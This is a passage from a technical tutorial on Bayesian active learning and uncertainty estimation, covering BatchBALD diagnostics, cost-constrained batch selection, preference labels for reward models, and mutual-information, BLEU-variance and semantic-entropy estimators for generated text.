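BatchBALD beat BALD on MNIST even using dropout, which gives only a crude posterior. Near-identical images get near-identical predictions under any fixed dropout mask, so this is enough to detect near-duplicates. It is probably much less reliable for detecting overlap between images that look different.

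Updating on new labels causes further problems. In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025) tested several common approximations on synthetic regression and real image classification. The approximate posteriors updated inconsistently, lost information from earlier data and gave predictions that no proper Bayesian model could give. They urge care in using these networks for active learning, and Hu and Mussmann cite the paper as a reason for choosing a linear model.

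One of the broken rules provides a test for ParBaLS. Under an exact Bayesian update, pretend labels can change a prediction, but its average over many sets of pretend labels stays the same. In the running example, a label for A moves the prediction for A' from 0.5 to either 0.82 or 0.18 with equal probability, so the average is still 0.5. If the average drifts after retraining, the retraining is using the model's own guesses as evidence.

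*Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference* (Kirsch, Kossen and Gal, 2022) proposes a more demanding test. It reweights the posterior samples by how well each predicted new labels, instead of retraining on those labels, then uses the new weights to predict other points. BatchBALD performs the same reweighting on imagined labels. The paper's first experiments, on MNIST with dropout, raised doubts about whether current methods can do this well for networks with many parameters.

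A labelled validation set allows a simpler version. For a group of n points with known labels, calculate

joint loss = −ln[(1/k) Σⱼ p(y₁ | ωⱼ) × … × p(yₙ | ωⱼ)]

and compare it with the sum of the n separate log losses. If the correlations are useful, the joint loss will be lower on average. For A and A', the separate losses add up to 1.386 nats. The joint loss is 0.892 if both labels are the same and 2.408 if they differ, so the model gains when it is right about the overlap and pays heavily when it is wrong. The groups should include some similar inputs, because randomly chosen ones may be too unrelated to reveal a difference.

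### Warning signs

| Sign | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Total score flattens near ln k | Too few posterior samples | Rescore the same batch with ten times as many |
| Fresh draws select a different batch | Random error in the scores | Redraw the label configurations and the posterior samples separately |
| A score or gain is negative | Overlap counted repeatedly, or random error | Calculate a batch of three or four points exactly |
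| The batch contains near-copies | Dropout masks that differ between inputs | Score one image twice |
| Accuracy is below random choice | Wrong target or poor posterior | Repeat both methods on data that already has labels |

A flat score can also mean that the model has little left to learn from the pool. Rescoring the batch with more posterior samples distinguishes the two cases. If the score rises from about 4.6 nats with 100 samples to well over 5 with 1,000, the ceiling was limiting the score. If it barely changes, the remaining points probably do overlap with the batch.

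A negative value has different causes in different methods. In BatchBALD with full enumeration, it must come from a bug or a tiny rounding error, but with sampled configurations it may only be noise. In 2-BALD, it usually comes from the pairwise terms, and the simplest remedy is to stop adding points to the batch.

Scoring a batch that contains the same image twice is a quick test for mistakes in the dropout code. The joint score must be lower than twice the single score unless the image scores zero. For A the correct joint score is 0.514 nats, and a result of 0.736, twice the single score, would mean the code has lost the correlations. If the code passes but near-copies still appear in batches, the model may be treating each copy's label as a fresh noisy measurement. Removing near-duplicates from the pool before scoring is then easier than changing the method.

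Poor performance against random choice is the hardest of these signs to confirm. On CIFAR-10 with batches of ten, BatchBALD finished 0.9 points below random choice in Hu and Mussmann's results. Their confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of nearly two points across runs of each method. At that level of variation, a 0.9-point gap would need about 34 runs of each method to reach two standard errors. A project that labels its data only once can't detect a difference this small, so the comparison has to use an older dataset that resembles the new one.

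### Labels with different costs

The methods so far assume that every label costs the same. *ConBatch-BAL* adapts BatchBALD to cases where it doesn't. The paper's example is inspecting buildings in Rotterdam, where the cost can be the distance between one building and the next or a price that depends on the neighbourhood. It tests two rules for spending a fixed budget per batch:

- The greedy rule picks the point with the highest joint score among those that the remaining budget can cover.
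- The threshold rule also limits the price of each point to the remaining budget divided by the number of places left in the batch.

Neither rule accounts for the information gained per unit of cost, and each can fail badly. Suppose we can spend ten units on up to ten points. A costs all ten units, while ten unrelated points, each as informative as B, cost one unit apiece. The greedy rule selects A and gains 0.368 nats, while the threshold rule selects the other ten and gains 1.93 nats. If those ten points were uninformative, the greedy rule would do better, because A costs more than the threshold rule allows at the first step.

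Both kinds of failure appeared in the experiments, which ran five seeds for each setting. When costs depended on the neighbourhood, many of the most informative buildings were in an expensive area. The greedy rule did better than the threshold rule on both building datasets, and on one of them the threshold rule did worse than random choice under a tight budget. On handwritten digits assigned to random addresses, informative images were spread across the city and the threshold rule did better.

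When the cost was travel distance, both rules reached the highest accuracy targets in fewer rounds than random choice did. They needed 20–43% fewer rounds to classify buildings by energy efficiency and 50–80% fewer to classify them by type. Without a limit, an average batch required about 25 km of travel. A limit of 2 km gave similar accuracy because there were usually informative buildings nearby.

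Fixed prices don't change the joint score, so it keeps its diminishing returns (submodularity), although *ConBatch-BAL* warns that costs may remove this property. But the 63% guarantee for simply taking the most informative affordable point no longer holds, as the example with A shows. Krause and Guestrin's method of choosing by gain per unit of cost has a guarantee for fixed prices, but that guarantee doesn't cover travel costs, because they depend on the order of the visits.

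Some labels are also incomplete. *Budget-constrained Active Learning to Effectively De-censor Survival Data* (Parsaee, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) considers medical studies that lost contact with some patients. Paying for another year of follow-up may reveal when a patient died or only that the patient was still alive a year later. The paper adapts BatchBALD by merging into one class all the outcomes that the follow-up could not tell apart. In its example, this reduces five time periods to three possible results, which would cut the label configurations for ten such patients from 9.8 million to 59,049. The adapted method beat eight alternatives on three survival datasets, including when patients had different follow-up costs.

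### Preference labels for language models

Developers often train language models on preference labels. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and a reward model learns to predict these choices. The responses, which may each be hundreds of tokens long, are inputs to the reward model. The label has only two values, so b comparisons have 2^b configurations, and the batch methods apply unchanged. Houlsby and colleagues treated preference learning as classification when they introduced BALD.

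A common type of reward model gives each response a numerical score. If the first response scores d higher than the second, the predicted probability that the annotator prefers it is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Each posterior sample is a different set of scores. If half the samples put the first response two points ahead and half put it two points behind, the predicted probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and the comparison has a BALD score of 0.328 nats.

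Two classes make the calculations easy, since BatchBALD can use exact tables for up to 13 chosen comparisons. The posterior may be a tighter limit. An ensemble of five reward models can represent at most 1.61 nats of information, little more than two fully informative comparisons provide. A Bayesian last layer on fixed features, similar to Hu and Mussmann's setup, could provide hundreds of samples instead. They tested text classification, not preferences, so their ranking of the methods may not carry over.

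Pairs in this kind of pool share responses. Eight responses to one prompt form 28 pairs, and each response appears in seven. If the model is uncertain about one response, top-b selection can fill much of a batch with comparisons that include it.

Pairwise scores can also miss some of the overlap. Suppose three responses are equally likely to be in any of their six possible orders, and annotators never make mistakes. Each of the three comparisons provides 0.693 nats on its own, while all three together provide ln 6 = 1.792 nats. The 2-BALD score for all three is 1.910 nats, which is too high because it only partly accounts for the fact that if the first response beats the second and the second beats the third, the first must also beat the third. This can happen whenever a batch includes all the comparisons among three responses.

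Real annotators make mistakes, so a second label for the same pair can be worth buying if it comes from a different person. Where annotators are paid by the hour, labels also vary in cost, because long responses take more time to read. Choosing comparisons by expected gain per minute would then make better use of the budget than treating all labels as equally expensive.

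## Estimating mutual information over a generated sequence

A reward model reads text and predicts a label with two possible values. A language model's output is the text itself, and even one sentence has far more possible values than the labels of a small batch of images. The text is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With V tokens in the vocabulary, an output of L tokens has V^L possible values. The translation models in Malinin and Gales (2020), *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, have a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, so a 30-token translation has about 10^138 possible values.

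A single sentence therefore plays the part of a batch. Each token corresponds to one label, and the complete sentence corresponds to a label configuration. One of BatchBALD's difficulties disappears, because the model generates the tokens and nobody has to choose them from a pool. But a new difficulty replaces it. The labels of a batch are independent once the parameters are fixed, while each token depends on the tokens before it:

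p(y | ω) = p(y₁ | ω) × p(y₂ | y₁, ω) × … × p(y_L | y₁, …, y_{L−1}, ω).

Models that work this way are called autoregressive. The formulas here omit the prompt or source sentence, which stays the same throughout. BatchBALD computes the entropy of the labels given the parameters by adding single-example terms. This doesn't work for a sentence, because the entropy of the second token depends on which token came first. Both terms of the mutual information therefore involve all V^L possible sentences.

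### Sampling sentences instead of listing them

Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020), in *Wat zei je?*, wanted to detect when a translation model receives input unlike its training data, such as Dutch sentences given to a model trained on German. They considered mutual information and entropy but rejected both for long sequences, writing that "even approximate integration over the product space becomes prohibitive" and citing BatchBALD. The product space is the set of all V^L sequences. Approximating an average over this set is fairly easy, even though listing every sequence is impossible.

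Entropy is an average surprise, so a sample of sentences is enough to estimate it. For an ensemble of k models:

1. Pick one of the models at random and let it generate a complete sentence.
2. Calculate the probability of that sentence under each of the k models, and average the k probabilities to get p(y).
3. Record the surprise, ln(1/p(y)).
4. Repeat this for m sentences and average the results.

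For a fixed ensemble, this estimate of the total entropy is unbiased, because p(y) is an average of k known numbers. Scoring the sentences takes m × L × k token predictions, or 30,000 for m = 100 sentences of L = 30 tokens and k = 10 models.

The error in the entropy estimate depends on how much the surprise varies from sentence to sentence, not on how many possible sentences were never drawn. Suppose the surprise of each token has a standard deviation of 1.5 nats and is uncorrelated across tokens. The surprise of a 30-token sentence then has a standard deviation of 8.2 nats, and the average over 100 sentences has a standard error of 0.82 nats, or 2% of an entropy of about 40 nats.

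The claim would be right if strings of tokens were drawn uniformly at random. As Notin, Hernández-Lobato and Gal (2021) point out in *Improving black-box optimization in VAE latent space using decoder uncertainty*, nearly all such strings would contribute almost nothing to the sum. Drawing strings from the model avoids this problem. BatchBALD also samples from its model, using 10,000 label configurations, so the paper that Xiao and colleagues cite contains an example of the approximation they call prohibitive. One of their own scores is close to a term of the entropy estimate. It averages the probability of one translation over several dropout samples, takes the logarithm, and divides by a length penalty. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes sampling many generations as a popular way to estimate uncertainty over sequences.

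### A small difference between large numbers

Mutual information is harder to estimate than total entropy because it is the difference between the total entropy and the average entropy of the individual models. As for a batch, this difference cannot exceed ln k, because the most one can learn from a sentence is which of the k models produced it. With ten models, the mutual information is at most 2.30 nats for a whole sentence, or an average of 0.077 nats per token if the sentence has 30 tokens.

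The two entropies are much larger. Malinin and Gales's English–German ensemble averaged 1.33 nats of surprise per token on reference translations, or about 40 nats for 30 tokens. If we estimated each entropy from its own 100 sentences, with the standard error of 0.82 from above, their difference would have a standard error of about 1.2 nats, which is half the largest value the mutual information could have.

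Most of this error cancels if both terms use the same sentences. For a sampled sentence y, let

wⱼ = p(y | ωⱼ) / Σᵢ p(y | ωᵢ)

be the probability that model j produced it. The estimator that Notin and colleagues propose then simplifies to

I(y; ω) ≈ average over the m sentences of [ln k − H(w)],

where H(w) is the entropy of the k weights. A sentence that clearly came from one model contributes ln k, and a sentence that every model finds equally likely contributes zero. Because every contribution lies between these limits, its standard deviation with ten models is at most 1.15 nats. The standard error from 100 sentences is therefore at most 0.12 nats, about a tenth of the error from separate estimates. The calculation needs only the sentence probabilities from step 2.

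Notin and colleagues used dropout samples to estimate the uncertainty of networks that generate molecules and arithmetic expressions. Their algorithm draws new masks to score each output, instead of keeping one fixed set that includes the mask used to generate it. The limits of zero and ln k still apply, but the estimate is biased when there are few masks, and it is always zero with a single scoring mask.

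The V^L possible sentences are therefore not a serious obstacle to estimating the mutual information of a fixed ensemble. The number of models is a serious obstacle, because if a sentence would really provide 10 nats about the parameters, representing that information would take about e^10, or 22,000, posterior samples. "Prohibitive" describes this average over parameters better than the average over sentences.

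The ceiling of ln k also makes it harder to rank prompts when the texts are long. Suppose that the model that produced a text gives each token a log-probability that is, on average, 0.05 nats higher than any other model gives it. After 1,000 tokens, the average difference is 50 nats, so the text almost certainly identifies its source and the mutual information is close to ln k. If this happens on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts, as it can, even the exact score no longer separates them.

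### Malinin and Gales's estimators

Malinin and Gales wanted scores they could calculate from the output the combined ensemble produces when it translates. They consider two versions of each score. The sequence-level version uses only the probabilities of the tokens in the sampled sentence. The chain-rule version goes through the sentence from left to right and, at every position, sums exactly over all V possible next tokens.

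| Estimator | Source of the sentences | Calculation for each sentence | Converges to its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total entropy, sequence-level | Ensemble | ln(1/p(y)) | Yes |
| Total entropy, chain rule | Ensemble | Add the exact entropies of the next-token distributions | Yes |
| Mutual information, sequence-level | One model at a time | ln p(y given ω) − ln p(y) | Yes |
| Mutual information, chain rule | Ensemble | Add the mutual information between each token and the model, with all models weighted equally | No |
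| Reverse mutual information, sequence-level | Ensemble | ln p(y) − average of ln p(y given ω) | Yes |
| Reverse mutual information, chain rule | Ensemble | Add the average KL divergence of the ensemble's next-token distribution from each model's | Yes |

They also divide every result by the length of the sentence.

The exact sums take little extra work, because a language model already computes the probabilities of all V possible next tokens. Ten models and 30 tokens give 12 million probabilities. Malinin and Gales expect the sums to give steadier estimates from few samples, because they remove the randomness of which token was sampled.

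*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) studies the same device for the KL divergence between two models. The result matters here because the mutual information is the average KL divergence of the individual models from the ensemble. Plain sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the divergence, but the estimate is noisy and can even be negative. In the paper's tests, which compared GPT-2 before and after training it to write positive film reviews, the exact sums reduced the variance substantially.

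They also state a proof that exact sums never increase the variance, but a small example contradicts it. Suppose one model produces the sequences "a", "b c" and "b d" with probability 1/3 each. A second model gives each of these probability 1/6 and "b e" the remaining 1/2. Every sequence from the first model is twice as likely under that model as under the second, so plain sampling always returns the correct divergence, ln 2 = 0.693 nats. The step-by-step version returns 0.082 if the sequence starts with "a" and 0.999 if it starts with "b", so its average is correct but its variance is higher. Exact sums are still a sensible default, though comparing the spread of the two estimates on real outputs is worthwhile.

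### One model per sentence or one per token

An ensemble's predictions for a sequence can be combined by averaging the models' probabilities for the whole sequence, or by averaging at each position and then multiplying. The two methods are the same for a single label but can differ for a sequence. Suppose two models each predict two tokens, and one gives a particular token a probability of 0.9 at both positions while the other gives it 0.1. As with point A and its copy in the earlier example, the probability that the token appears twice is 0.41 under the first method and 0.25 under the second.

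The first calculation assumes that one model generates the whole sentence. The second assumes that a new model is chosen at random for every token, which is the same mistake as changing the dropout mask between the points of a batch. Only the first matches the mutual information between the sentence and one set of parameters. However, Malinin and Gales found that the second produced slightly better translations. For English–German, it scored 30.1 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation, compared with 29.9 for the first and an average of 28.8 for single models. They could not explain the advantage, but suggested that the second calculation suits beam search, the usual decoding method, which keeps a few of the most promising partial translations and extends them token by token.

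The choice of model weights also determines whether token-level scores can be added up. Together, the two tokens provide 0.514 nats about which model is generating, the same as the labels for A and its copy. The second token adds less because the first has already shifted the weights. Weighting the models equally at both positions gives a total of 0.736 nats, which is above the limit of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats for two models.

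Malinin and Gales's chain-rule estimator weights the models equally at every token, so its sum can exceed ln k, the limit on the true mutual information for k models. Over L tokens, the sum can reach L ln k. For ten models and 30 tokens, that is 69 nats, while the true mutual information cannot exceed 2.30. They state that the estimator does not converge to the mutual information, however many sentences it uses. Weighting each model by the probability it assigned to the preceding tokens would correct this, and the calculation already produces those probabilities.

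The equally weighted sum is still meaningful. It is the information the sentence would provide about all L choices of model if a new model were chosen at every token. Because it keeps growing with length, it can also distinguish between long texts whose exact scores are all close to ln k.

### Reverse mutual information

Mutual information averages the KL divergence of each model from the ensemble. Reverse mutual information, which Malinin and Gales introduce, averages the divergence of the ensemble from each model:

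RMI = average over the models of E[ln p(y) − ln p(y | ω)],

where y comes from the ensemble. Since the sentences come from the combined ensemble, the usual output of a translation system is enough to estimate it.

Reverse mutual information has no ln k ceiling. If one model gives almost no probability to a sentence that another often produces, the logarithm becomes very large. The table extends the two-model example to longer sequences.

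| Score in nats | 1 token | 2 tokens | 30 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.368 | 0.514 | 0.693 |
| Equally weighted token sum | 0.368 | 0.736 | 11.0 |
| Reverse mutual information | 0.511 | 1.243 | 25.7 |

After 30 tokens, the mutual information has stopped growing because the text is already enough to identify the model that generated it. Reverse mutual information still measures how much the models' predictions differ, but it doesn't split the total entropy into epistemic and aleatoric parts, and one badly calibrated model can dominate it.

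### Dividing by length

Longer sentences usually have higher entropy, so an unadjusted score tends to flag long outputs. Malinin and Gales measured how well each score finds bad outputs with and without dividing it by length, on a scale where random ranking gets 0 and perfect ranking gets 100. On recordings of meetings, dividing by length raised the result for the equally weighted sum of token-level mutual information from −1.2 to 53.5, and for sequence-level total entropy from 26.6 to 66.8. On English–German translation, it raised the result for total entropy from 30.7 to 46.6.

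The main exception was French text given to the English–German models. Scores that were not divided by length were better at recognising this text as unfamiliar. The models mostly copied it into the output with high confidence. Malinin and Gales suggest that a long sentence is more likely to contain a token that the models fail to copy, and that dividing by length hides the resulting disagreement. But dividing by length helped most of the scores on German input, which also triggered copying.

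Dividing the exact mutual information by length has a different problem once the mutual information reaches its ceiling. With ten models, the ceiling is about 2.3 nats, so a 10-token output scores 0.23 nats per token and a 100-token output scores 0.023. The score then mainly measures how short the output is.

The score also depends on whether we divide by length before or after averaging. Suppose a model gives either a one-token or a nine-token answer, with equal probability and no other uncertainty. The entropy is 0.693 nats and the average length is five tokens, which gives 0.139 nats per token. Dividing the surprise of each answer by its own length and then averaging, as Malinin and Gales do, gives 0.385. Xiao and colleagues adjust for length much less, dividing the log probability of a translation of L tokens by ((5 + L)/6)^0.6. For 30 tokens, the divisor is 2.9 instead of 30. Scores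 from different papers are therefore rarely comparable, even if they have the same name.

### What the translation experiments found

Malinin and Gales trained ten translation models for each of two language pairs, and six speech recognition models, each from a different random initialisation. They generated outputs with beam search and weighted each candidate by its probability. Unlike random sampling, this gives a biased estimate, because it ignores sentences outside the beam. They argue that random sampling would need far too many draws, but part of their concern is finding good translations, which is harder than estimating an average.

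Total entropy worked best for finding bad outputs. On English–German translation, its sequence-level version scored 45.8, compared with 28.9 for the best measure of disagreement between models. This makes sense because a translation can be wrong when the sentence is ambiguous, even if all the models agree about how uncertain the translation is.

The measures of disagreement were more useful for detecting unfamiliar input. The next table gives the area under the ROC curve, in percent, for the English–German models. This is the chance that an unfamiliar sentence scores higher than a familiar one, so random scores would give 50. The two middle columns use token-level mutual information but combine the models' predictions differently.

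| Unfamiliar input | Total entropy, chain rule | Token sum, averaged tokens | Token sum, averaged sequences | Reverse mutual information, sequence-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of spoken English | 66.0 | 73.2 | 58.1 | 75.0 |
| English with shuffled tokens | 82.9 | 96.7 | 72.1 | 96.5 |
| French | 27.1 | 65.2 | 23.4 | 79.6 |
| German | 40.8 | 76.1 | 41.9 | 89.2 |

Total entropy did worse than chance on French and German because copying made the models more confident than on English. Measures of disagreement between the models usually did better. When English–French models received German text, however, the equally weighted token sum scored only 38.9 and reverse mutual information 67.8.

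The score for averaged sequences weights the models by the preceding tokens when combining their predictions, but weights them equally when averaging their entropies. Because these weights differ, the entropy of the combined prediction minus the average entropy can be negative. No experiment in the paper tests the sum with consistent weights, so the poor results for averaged sequences do not show that exact mutual information works badly.

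In speech recognition, the choice of uncertainty measure made little difference. The models were close to certain on familiar speech, so almost any measure rose on anything else. Ensembling improved output quality mostly through the first four to six models in translation and the first two to three in speech recognition. Mutual information has an even lower maximum in ensembles that small.

### Substitutes for full ensembles

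Training ten large language models to measure their disagreement is usually too expensive. An earlier paper, *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties* (Fathullah, Xia and Gales, 2023), compressed an ensemble into one translation model, trained to predict the average and spread of the ensemble's logits, the raw scores behind its token probabilities. The compressed model was up to about 10% better than the ensemble at detecting unfamiliar input. But it predicts the spread separately at each position, so sampling from it does not simulate one ensemble member scoring the whole sentence. It can therefore provide token-level scores, but not the joint mutual information.

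Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a pretrained model and trains an adapter, a set of small matrices that slightly change the model's weights. Several adapters can share one copy of the model. For example, *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) trains five adapters from different random seeds, takes one answer from each, and measures how much the answers differ in meaning.

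Other methods learn a distribution over adapters and draw samples from it. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) draws ten random masks. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) needs almost no more memory than ordinary LoRA, but generating predictions takes 1.5 times as long with two samples and 2.8 times as long with four. *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference* (2026) typically uses 20 evenly spaced points along a curve of adapters. Mutual information can be at most 1.39 nats with four samples, 2.30 with ten and 3.00 with 20.

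Adapters can also end up too similar. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) trained five adapters on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, to search for better solutions to mathematical problems. They rewarded outputs on which the adapters disagreed. Most tokens in code are brackets, indentation and other routine elements, so they averaged the token-level mutual information over only the 7% of positions where it was highest. In pilot runs, the adapters became nearly identical within two or three rounds of training, and this average fell below 0.001.

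Riaz and colleagues prevented this with a penalty that pushes the adapters towards different directions of the model's internal inputs. With the penalty, the mutual information stayed three to four orders of magnitude higher, and the best solution improved on three of four problems. The penalty is useful for exploration, but it makes the score harder to interpret as epistemic uncertainty, because some of the disagreement now comes from the penalty itself and the adapters it forces apart may not resemble draws from a posterior.

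Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, found that models disagree less the later in training they branch off from one another. They infer that LoRA ensembles, which branch off after pretraining, lack much of the diversity of models trained separately from the start.

Even separately trained models can share errors, which their disagreement cannot reveal. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split a model's avoidable loss into the part that combining several models removes and the part that remains. In pairs of Qwen models, a tenfold increase in size reduced the removable part by about 24% and the remaining part by about 47%, so disagreement captures a growing share of the avoidable loss as models get larger. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) avoids the problem in principle by defining epistemic uncertainty as the gap between a model and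 an ideal one, which includes shared errors. However, this gap is difficult to estimate without access to the ideal model.

### What learned estimators measure

Several recent methods train a neural network to estimate mutual information, including for discrete sequences. Most of them cannot replace the calculations above because they concern different variables.

Wang, Sharma and Li (2026), in *Neural Estimation of Pairwise Mutual Information in Masked Discrete Sequence Models*, estimate the mutual information between pairs of missing tokens. Their models fill in masked positions in any order, and can safely fill in two at once if the tokens are nearly independent. Calculating the exact values for a Sudoku grid, with 81 cells and nine digits, takes 730 passes through the model, so they train a small extra network to predict the values. On hard puzzles, using this network reduced the average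 number of passes from 53.9 to 15.2, and accuracy rose from 61.6% to 63.6%. But this mutual information is between tokens under one fixed set of parameters, so it can be high even when there is no uncertainty about the parameters.

The diffusion method of Foresti and colleagues estimates the mutual information between two sets of discrete data, such as documents and their summaries. It can also estimate the entropy of one set, but an autoregressive model already gives the exact probability of each sentence, so simple sampling can estimate the entropy without training another network. In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 625,000 synthetic datasets to predict mutual information directly from 10 to 500 pairs of observations. The variables had between 2 and 32 dimensions, far fewer than the number of weights in a language model.

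Some methods report a mutual information even though they sample from only one model. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) prompts one model repeatedly, groups programs that behave the same way, and calculates mutual information over the groups. The score reflects how the model's answers depend on one another. It can help flag programs that may be wrong, but it differs from the mutual information between output and parameters, which is zero when there is only one set of parameters.

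## Measuring disagreement between whole sampled outputs

Ensemble estimators like those of Malinin and Gales need the probability of every sampled sentence under every model. A simpler approach is to generate a few complete outputs for the same input and measure how much they differ. The meaning of the result depends on where the outputs come from and what counts as a difference.

### Comparing the words of translations

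Xiao and colleagues judged that mutual information takes too much computation for long sequences, so they measured the variance of a model's translations instead. Variance is normally calculated from a mean, and sentences don't have an obvious one. But the variance of a number is also half the average squared difference between two independent draws, and this formula works for anything with a measure of distance.

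For the distance they used BLEU, which measures how many of the short word sequences in one text (usually one to four words long) also appear in another, with a penalty for texts that are too short. It is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no overlap, so 1 − BLEU can serve as a distance. They define BLEU variance as

BLEUVar = E over ω of E over y, y′ of (1 − BLEU(y, y′))²,

where both y and y′ come from the same model, p(y | ω). What they compute is

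BLEUVar ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 − BLEU(dᵢ, dⱼ))², summing over i ≠ j,

where dᵢ is the translation that beam search finds with dropout mask i. They leave out constant factors, which don't affect the ranking of inputs.

These two formulas measure different things. Suppose a sentence has two good translations with no words in common. If every posterior sample gives each translation a probability of ½, two draws from the same sample differ half the time, so the definition gives 0.5. The estimator gives zero, provided beam search always breaks the tie the same way. Suppose instead that five of ten masks assign probability 1 to one translation and the other five assign probability 1 to the other. The definition gives zero because each model always produces the same output, while the estimator averages 0.56 because 50 of the 90 ordered pairs differ.

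The definition therefore measures variety within each model, which is closer to aleatoric uncertainty, while the estimator measures disagreement between models, which is closer to the epistemic uncertainty that Xiao and colleagues wanted. But the estimator uses only the top translation from each mask. If five masks give the first translation a probability of 0.51 and the other five give it 0.49, the estimate is again 0.56, even though the choice of translation would provide only 0.0002 nats of information about the parameters.

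With ten masks, the method needs ten beam searches and 90 BLEU scores, one for each ordered pair of translations, because swapping the two texts can change the score. The searches take nearly all the computation. The system then outputs the translation that differs least from the other nine.

### German, Dutch and the retention curve

Xiao and colleagues trained a translation model on 4.6 million German–English sentence pairs and tested it on 3,000 German sentences and 3,000 Dutch ones. Dutch shares many words with German, so the Dutch input looks plausible to someone who speaks neither language. For each score, they kept only the most certain fraction of the translations, measured their BLEU against human references, and plotted the results for different fractions as a retention curve.

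On the German sentences, the most certain 20% by BLEU variance had a BLEU score of 42.9 out of 100, and the most certain 40% had a score of 39.4. Random selections scored about 32. On the mixed set, the curve for the most certain half nearly matched the curve for German alone, so most of the Dutch must have ended up in the other half. BLEU variance did far better on the mixed set than the beam search score of a single network or the averaged sequence probability.

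Sentence length doesn't explain the result. In every length band, the average BLEU variance was about 1,500 to 2,800 for German sentences and about 4,800 to 7,000 for Dutch ones, on a scale where 10,000 means no overlap.

The advantage disappeared on familiar input. For English–German translation with the full training set, dropout-based scores did slightly worse than the single network's beam score, even with five times as many samples. When Xiao and colleagues cut the training set to 50,000 pairs, BLEU variance did better.

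These results are for a 2020 translation model. Its output on the Dutch test often broke down into repeated word fragments, which made disagreement easy to detect because two broken translations rarely match. Current language models usually stay fluent when they are wrong. BLEU variance then has two problems, because it treats paraphrases as disagreement and is zero when every mask produces the same mistake.

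### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy deals with the paraphrases. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it for question answering, using a single unmodified language model:

1. Sample m answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each one entails the other in the context of the question.
3. Add up the probability of each group and calculate the entropy over the groups.

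Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia ten times and get ten differently worded answers, seven meaning Canberra and three meaning Sydney. Counting each wording as a separate outcome gives a string entropy of ln 10 = 2.303 nats. Grouping the answers by meaning gives a semantic entropy of 0.7 ln(1/0.7) + 0.3 ln(1/0.3) = 0.611 nats. If all ten wordings had meant Canberra, the string entropy would still be 2.303 nats, but the semantic entropy would be zero.

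Grouping reduces the number of possible outcomes from V^L strings to the number of meanings the model might plausibly express, which is often small, so a few samples can be enough. Counting usually underestimates entropy by (q − 1)/(2m), which is only about 0.05 nats for q = 2 meanings and m = 10 answers. However, small samples can still miss rare meanings. Ten samples miss a meaning with a probability of 10% about 35% of the time, and if the other 90% all share one meaning, the score is then zero.

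Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call this counting method the discrete version of semantic entropy in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It needs only the text of the answers. Their standard version adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group and rescales the totals to sum to one. The two versions performed similarly.

The 2023 formula was different, and it looks like a mistake. It averages ln(1/p) over the groups with equal weight, and Kuhn and colleagues call this an unbiased estimate of the entropy. In their example, the model assigns a total probability of 0.9 to Paris and 0.1 to London, which gives an entropy of 0.325 nats. With enough samples to find both groups and their probabilities, the formula gives 1.204 nats. Farquhar and colleagues fix this by weighting each group by its probability.

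### What semantic entropy costs and catches

Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers, plus one at low temperature, which is the answer they judge. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) therefore lists the method as taking 11 times as much computation as a single answer, or six times as much with five samples.

The grouping adds some work. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but each new answer only has to be compared with one member of each existing group. The Canberra example takes between 11 and 15 comparisons, each in both directions. Kuhn and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier for the comparisons, and it agreed with their manual labels 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another. Farquhar and colleagues settled on GPT-3.5.

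The usual measure is again the area under the ROC curve, here for telling wrong answers from right ones, where random scores get 0.5. On the trivia question set TriviaQA, Kuhn and colleagues got 0.83 using semantic entropy with a 30-billion-parameter model. Counting the distinct meanings got 0.79, because wrongly answered questions had 3.89 meanings on average and correctly answered ones had 1.89. Over 30 combinations of model and task, Farquhar and colleagues measured an average of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy without grouping answers by meaning.

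The grouping can also be too strict. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a television service had launched, some answers gave the full date and others only the year. A date entails its year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in two groups and flagged a correct one as unreliable.

Longer texts need a different procedure, because two biographies of the same person rarely entail each other. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and calculated the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this method detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true. However, the number of model calls grows with the number of claims and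 questions.

### One model, two kinds of uncertainty

Semantic entropy computed from a single model can't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. In BALD's terms, it is the output's entropy for one fixed ω, which belongs to the noise term. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) calls semantic entropy a measure of aleatoric semantic uncertainty.

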